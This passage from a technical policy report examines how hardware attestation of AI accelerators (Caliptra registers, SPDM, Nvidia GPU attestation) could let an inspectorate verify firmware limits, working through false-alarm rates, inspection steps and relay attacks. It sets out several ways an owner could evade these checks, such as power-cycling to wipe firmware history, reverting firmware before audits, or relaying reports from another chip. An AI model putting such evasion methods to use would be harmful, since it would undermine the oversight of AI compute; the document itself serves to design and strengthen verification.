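To find out which versions ran, the verifier replays a log, as it would with a TPM. Here the log would list A, B and A. If the owner deleted B from it, the remaining entries would give H(H(0 || a) || a), which does not match c₃.

The verifier also needs the measurement of every release the device might have run, including old and withdrawn ones. The manufacturer can't realistically publish a reference value for every possible history. With ten releases and up to five updates after the initial start, there are

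10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶ = 1,111,110

possible histories. This has a useful side effect. If an owner claimed to have lost the log, the verifier could try all 1,111,110 sequences in seconds and identify the right one. Twenty updates would make the search impractical, as would a single release whose measurement the verifier did not know.

Healthy devices running the same firmware can also have different cumulative values. A device that started with firmware A and updated to B holds H(H(0 || a) || b), while one that started with B holds H(0 || b). A verifier that expected one cumulative value across a data centre would flag many devices because they had updated at different times.

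CHIPS Alliance gives an example with a known bad version B between two good versions, A and C. A record of only the boot version and the current version would be the same for a device that went from A to C directly and one that went through B. The cumulative register distinguishes them, but the verifier has to make its checks in the right order:

1. It checks the device's identity and the certificate for the first replaceable code, which records the runtime firmware in the registers.
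2. It checks the runtime certificate to make sure that B is not running now, because B might report the register falsely.
3. It compares the log with register 3 and looks for B in the log.
4. It checks the signature over its nonce. Caliptra includes register 3 in the derivation of the signing key and in that key's certificate, so the signature is tied to this history.

If B ran earlier, the first replaceable code recorded it in register 3 before handing over control, and B could not erase that record.

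But B could have altered other measurements. Caliptra keeps some measurements of the chip's other components in ordinary working memory, which the next firmware version inherits. These measurements may matter most to a supervising body, because a usage limit would probably be in the accelerator's own firmware rather than in Caliptra's. That body should rely on them only after confirming that no flawed version of Caliptra's firmware has run since the cold boot.

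The chip's other components can restart or update separately, so Caliptra keeps a reset counter for each one. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a component starts with firmware A at count 0 and restarts once. It then updates to B at count 2 and restarts twice more, ending at count 4. The event log contains only A at 0 and B at 2, but the verifier can still work out the full sequence A, A, B, B, B and calculate the expected cumulative value.

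A counter of this kind might have helped with the H100 that failed at index 9 after reboots. If it failed because the GPU added the same measurement twice, the verifier could have used a signed reset count to account for the repeat.

### What the cumulative record leaves out

The record includes a change only if something measures the new code and adds the measurement to a register. A change made directly in memory, outside the update process, affects neither the current nor the cumulative value. Caliptra's firmware is harder to change this way because it runs on a separate processor that other parts of the chip can't access. The accelerator's other processors may not have this protection.

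The registers also lose their contents when the power goes off. An owner could start a device with B, run it for a month, turn it off, and start it with A just before an inspection. Both registers would then hold H(0 || a), as if B had never run. A warm reset doesn't clear the cumulative record, which runs from the last cold boot. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes separate procedures for cold boots, warm resets and firmware updates.

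A supervising body could save each device's cumulative value and compare it with the value at the next inspection. If the old value was c₂, the new one should be c₂ or an extension of it. Any other value would mean the device had lost power, and the body would have no firmware history for part of the interval. But a device that has never had a hitless update holds c₁ after every cold boot with A. Its owner could turn it off, run B, turn it off again and return to A, and the saved value would still match. An SPDM session kept open between inspections would reveal the power cuts.

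Caliptra's fuses can permanently block a bad release by setting the lowest security version number that firmware must have for Caliptra to start it. Once this minimum is above B's number, the owner can't go back to B even after a power cut. Manufacturers can disable this protection, so a verifier should check the setting, which Caliptra measures into registers 0 and 1. The minimum applies only to Caliptra's firmware, so the accelerator's other firmware would need its own protection.

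DMTF also defines an optional SPDM status bit that shows whether anyone has activated invasive debugging since the device left manufacturing mode. Unlike Caliptra's registers, this bit must survive power cuts to serve its purpose. It does not show when the debugging took place or what anyone changed.

### Which accelerators include Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products. The phrase describes a plan to include Caliptra in future chips. The specification does not name any products.

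The manufacturers' announcements do not settle whether their accelerators use Caliptra. AMD's (2026) launch announcement for its MI400 series of data-centre GPUs lists secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and hardware-based protections, but does not mention Caliptra. Jon Peddie Research reports that one GPU in the series, the MI455X, has a silicon root of trust and supports SPDM. Both features are consistent with Caliptra, but also with a design of AMD's own.

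Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in a security chip for server platforms, which is not an accelerator. Nvidia helped launch Caliptra, but the H100 starts from Nvidia's own Foundation Security Processor. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced conference talks on Caliptra by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not name an accelerator that contained it.

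None of these documents confirms that any accelerator on sale in late 2026 includes Caliptra, but they don't rule it out, since a launch announcement can omit the name of an internal security block. Before relying on a cumulative record, a supervising body would need the manufacturer to confirm in writing the Caliptra version, the mode, and which components deposit measurements. It could then test a spare device by installing A, then B, then A again without turning off the power, and checking that the signed cumulative value is c₃.

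## A worked example: measurement failures across 10,000 supervised accelerators

Suppose an inspectorate supervises a company with 10,000 accelerators. The chips' firmware limits how many can work on one job, and the company has agreed not to change the limit. Once a month the inspectorate sends each chip a nonce, collects the signed reports and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values. A few dozen chips fail. All the rates in this example are assumptions, because nobody appears to have published how often healthy accelerators fail attestation.

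### The owner as suspect

Confidential computing, by contrast, assumes that a customer who rents a virtual machine on someone else's server trusts the software inside it but not the host. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's GPUs, an attacker who controls the host can also move a GPU from one virtual machine to another or remove it from the server. The virtual machine is trusted and has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who takes it over undermines the GPU's protections too.

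In the example, the company runs both the host and the virtual machine, so it already controls the half of the system that the design trusts. That half includes software that the GPU never measures, such as the kernel driver.

Missing reports also matter more to an inspectorate than to a cloud customer. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, and Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can deny service at will. A cloud customer who receives no report can withhold the data, but an inspectorate learns nothing about a chip that may be running at full speed, so its rules have to attach consequences to missing reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off hardware whenever the supervising body could not get enough assurance about its use. Inspectors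 or other approved methods would then confirm that it stayed off.

Nvidia's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that customers must therefore trust the cloud operator to guard the hardware, which is why hardware makers and cloud companies offer these services together. The inspectorate can't trust the company it is inspecting to do this, and with 10,000 accelerators, that company could afford to ruin a few.

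Attestation in general does allow for a hostile owner. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, explains that ordinary internet protocols guard against an attacker on the network, while attestation has to deal with one who may have administrator rights on the device or physical control of it. To handle such an owner, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for a security system on each accelerator that can check workloads and control the chip's use, and that an owner can't escape by openly disabling it. For chips already in use, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests building on GPUs' existing attestation and adding seals and cameras to reveal tampering.

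### Proposals for supervising chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an ambitious use of attestation, in which chips sign certificates about their work, such as that a particular model came from particular code and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged that such attestation needed more research before regulators could rely on it for accelerators, mainly because confidential computing did not yet support jobs on several GPUs. That limit no longer holds within one server, where researchers have tested eight B200s together in confidential mode, but large training runs use many servers.

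The US bills closest to becoming law deal with where chips are, not what firmware they run. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect such diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. "Company attestations" presumably means statements by companies, not signed measurements.

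The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the act in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, relayed a report that an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members wanted in the final package. Congress had not yet passed the act.

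Any requirements for firmware and workloads would come later. The Senate bill, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year to assess further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification. The department could then require them within two years of the assessment. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, those requirements might not apply until the end of 2029.

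Supporters argue that much of the necessary technology already exists. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to the attestation features in modern GPUs. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check would give enforcers an early signal and raise smugglers' risk of getting caught. The cost looks modest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that measuring how quickly chips respond would require 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

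The industry's position is less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a cosponsor in the House, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

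The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that compulsory tracking could make chips less secure. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that honest companies would spend time and money reporting false positives while smugglers carried on, and calls this "regulatory theater". The objection about false positives applies fully to firmware attestation, but the security objection applies less, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already sign their measurements.

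*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would produce useful leads at a bearable cost if physical inspections followed them up. It also concludes that the checks' shortcomings had received too little attention.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence comes closest to routine attestation of a large fleet. The owner installs an open-source program on each server, which collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's verification service. The service returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence is free, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so a fleet of H100s would need another way to attest its chips. *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Nvidia's tracking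 software could also estimate a GPU's location from response delays.

The software is for owners who want to find problems in their own fleets. It is opt-in, as Nvidia emphasised in December 2025, so a dishonest owner could leave it off some servers. The results appear on the owner's dashboard. An inspectorate would need a complete list of chips, its own nonces and the full signed reports rather than just a pass or fail result.

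### How many alarms are real

Assume that the company has altered 10 of its 10,000 chips and that 60% of altered chips show a mismatch. Assume also that 0.5% of the other chips show one for innocent reasons, such as a reboot or a memory repair. The expected numbers are:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.6 = 6
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50

The inspectorate therefore receives about 56 alarms, of which 6, or 11%, are real. In general, with N chips, of which A are altered,

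share of alarms that are real = A·d / (A·d + (N − A)·f)

where d is the fraction of altered chips that show a mismatch and f is the fraction of unaltered chips that do. An altered chip is 120 times as likely as an unaltered one to fail, but the unaltered chips outnumber the altered ones by 999 to 1.

The total number of alarms does not reveal the problem either. With no altered chips, the inspectorate would expect 50 alarms a month. If the failures were independent, that total would commonly vary by about 7 in either direction, so a month with 56 alarms would look normal.

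Suppose known causes explain 90% of the innocent mismatches. About 5 false alarms remain alongside the 6 real ones, so the share of real alarms rises to 6 in 11, or about 55%. The total also becomes more informative, because innocent faults that average 5 unexplained alarms a month would produce 11 or more by chance in only about one month in 70.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time, before the inspectorate has explained any of the alarms.

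| Change to the assumptions | Real alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 56 | 11% |
| 1 altered chip | 0.6 | 51 | 1% |
| 100 altered chips | 60 | 110 | 55% |
| 20% of altered chips show a mismatch | 2 | 52 | 4% |
| 2% of unaltered chips show a mismatch | 6 | 206 | 3% |
| 0.05% of unaltered chips show a mismatch | 6 | 11 | 55% |

Cutting innocent mismatches by 90% has the same effect as explaining 90% of them. A manufacturer that fixed its measuring faults and published complete manifests could therefore help an inspectorate as much as a large team of investigators would.

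The number of false alarms also depends on how often the chips are checked. If innocent mismatches come and go at random, daily checks with the same mismatch rate would produce about 50 false alarms a day, or some 18,000 a year. If they come from permanent changes, such as blown fuses, the same 50 chips will fail every day and the inspectorate will have to explain each one only once.

Four of the altered chips still produce matching reports, because the company changed something unmeasured or made the change after measurement. Explaining more false alarms doesn't help find these chips. A matching report lowers the probability that a chip was altered only from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 9,944, or about 1 in 2,500.

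The 60% detection rate is the least certain assumption. One company would probably alter all its chips in the same way, so either all ten would show a mismatch or none would. The company can also run Nvidia's verifier itself and reject any alteration that fails. Against a careful owner, the detection rate could be close to zero, and nearly every alarm would then be false. The measurements would still have some use, because they would have forced the owner to give up the alterations that the verifier can detect. But the inspectorate could not tell from the reports whether a low number of real alarms reflected deterrence or evasion.

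### Investigating the alarms

An inspectorate can't take apart 56 accelerators every month, so it should start with the easiest checks. The table shows the results of two such checks in the example, assuming that a power cycle clears 30 of the innocent mismatches, known advisories explain another 15, and all six real ones remain.

| Stage | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share that are real |
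|---|---|---|---|
| First reports | 50 | 6 | 11% |
| After a full power cycle | 20 | 6 | 23% |
| After comparison with advisories | 5 | 6 | 55% |

After saving the original evidence, the inspectorate should have the company cut the power completely and attest again, since a reboot can itself cause a mismatch. Passing the second test does not fully clear a chip, because the power cut erases anything held only in memory and gives the company a chance to restore the approved firmware. The inspectorate should ideally watch the power cycle, and it should keep a list of chips that passed only afterwards. Any that fail again next month deserve a closer look.

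The inspectorate compares each mismatch with known advisories. The explanation has to fit the particular chip, so a claimed memory repair needs a repair record. If the inspectorate accepted the company's word, the company could use the same explanation for altered chips. If this led the inspectorate to dismiss three of the six real alarms, only three of the eight remaining alarms would be real, and seven altered chips would have escaped investigation.

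Checking whether alarms cluster can reveal a shared cause. Suppose the 10,000 chips are in 20 halls of 500, and 6 of the last 11 alarms come from one hall. If alarms were independent and equally likely in every hall, the chance of any hall having at least six of them would be about 1 in 8,600. The alarms in that hall therefore probably share a cause, but it may be innocent, such as a firmware release with no published manifest.

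Sorting the failures by delivery batch, hall, job and administrator can narrow down the cause. Failures from a manufacturing fault should cluster in one delivery batch, even if the company has divided the batch between halls. Failures from tampering are more likely to cluster in one hall, in one job or under one group of administrators. The inspectorate can also ask the manufacturer whether unrelated customers have reported the same digest. If they have, a common fault is the more likely explanation. If six chips share a digest that nobody else has seen, the case for an inspection is strong.

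**Physical inspection.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends a similar order for finding smuggled chips. Cheap remote checks run continuously, and inspectors visit high-risk sites or investigate anomalies. The paper rates on-site inspections as highly effective but labour-intensive.

Inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the missing equipment, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check everyone's credentials against a list sent in advance, confirm that the equipment works, and examine its labels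 for tampering.

Inspectors can't detect altered firmware by looking at a card, but during a visit they can choose a chip, watch it restart, attest it through their own equipment and remove it for laboratory tests. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, which require an owner to send back selected chips at short notice. For a firmware investigation, the chips could go to the manufacturer or an independent laboratory.

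Advance notice would weaken either method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the House text for listing "periodic" audits as an option without requiring them to be random, since an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment. An owner with altered firmware might only need to reinstall the approved version before the audit.

The inspectorate should also examine some chips that passed, since this procedure can't find the other four altered chips any other way. Random selection is inefficient because so few of the passing chips are altered. Even with a perfect laboratory test, the inspectorate would have to examine about 1,600 of the 9,944 passing chips for an even chance of finding at least one of the four.

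Random sampling is more likely to detect a larger violation. Ten chips are a thousandth of the fleet and would add little to a large training run. If the company altered 500 chips and all of them passed attestation, a random sample of about 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling could therefore protect well against a large violation that attestation missed, if the laboratory test could recognise the alteration.

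### Genuine reports from another machine

All these figures assume that each report comes from the chip the inspectorate meant to check. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced the report, but not that the chip is in the machine under inspection.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found a related weakness in attested TLS. This adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, so that a client can check the software on the server it contacts. Ordinary TLS uses a certificate to check the server's long-term identity. The protocols they analysed, one from Intel and one a draft IETF standard, sent attestation evidence in place of that certificate. The client could learn what software the server ran, but not which server it was. Someone could therefore divert the connection to another machine running the same software,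 and one compromised machine anywhere could endanger every connection of this type.

Fixing the diversion problem still left *relay* attacks, in which a client accepts genuine evidence from a different machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes these attacks. A nonce doesn't prevent them, because an attacker can pass the nonce to another machine and return that machine's new report.

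The researchers examined seven ways to tie the evidence to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The methods used nonces, the server's public key and an early value from the handshake, alone or in combination. They proved all seven insecure using ProVerif, a program for formally analyzing security protocols. The result depends on assumptions about what an attacker can obtain, including a temporary key from the server's software, so it does not mean that anyone can relay any report.

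The flaw affected real products, and one of the resulting vulnerability notices had a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The draft standard's authors withdrew it in July 2026, and the software company Privasys moved to another method in September. In a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said that the affected systems included one for Meta's AI, and that the security company Trail of Bits had not found the flaw in an extensive review.

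Sardar proposes to fix this by attesting after the handshake and including a value derived from the connection's keys in the signed evidence. Evidence that another machine produced for a different connection would then contain the wrong value. In April 2026, a formal proof of this method was still in progress.

The value would help an inspectorate only if the inspectorate also recognised the software that supplied it, as with the digest that joins CPU and GPU reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) offers a different defence, which is to prove that the machine belongs to an organisation trusted to prevent physical attacks. That could reassure a cloud customer, but it would not help an inspectorate that suspects the organisation itself.

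Each GPU has its own identity certificate, so the inspectorate could register all 10,000 certificates at delivery and require one report from each chip in every round. It could then detect a report from an unregistered chip, or two reports from the same chip in one round. But the company could still keep its registered chips fully compliant and train models on others it had never declared.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that estimates a chip's maximum distance from trusted servers at known locations by measuring how long its answers take to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose signed answer arrives within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. This could expose a report sent from another country, but not one sent from the next rack. To rule out a report from the next rack, an inspector would have to physically isolate the machine and confirm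 that the expected chip still answers.

If someone extracts a chip's signing key, its reports become worthless as evidence. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose identifying GPUs by the physical characteristics of their hardware. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which would put the accelerator and a separate security processor in an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. The paper estimates that this would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.
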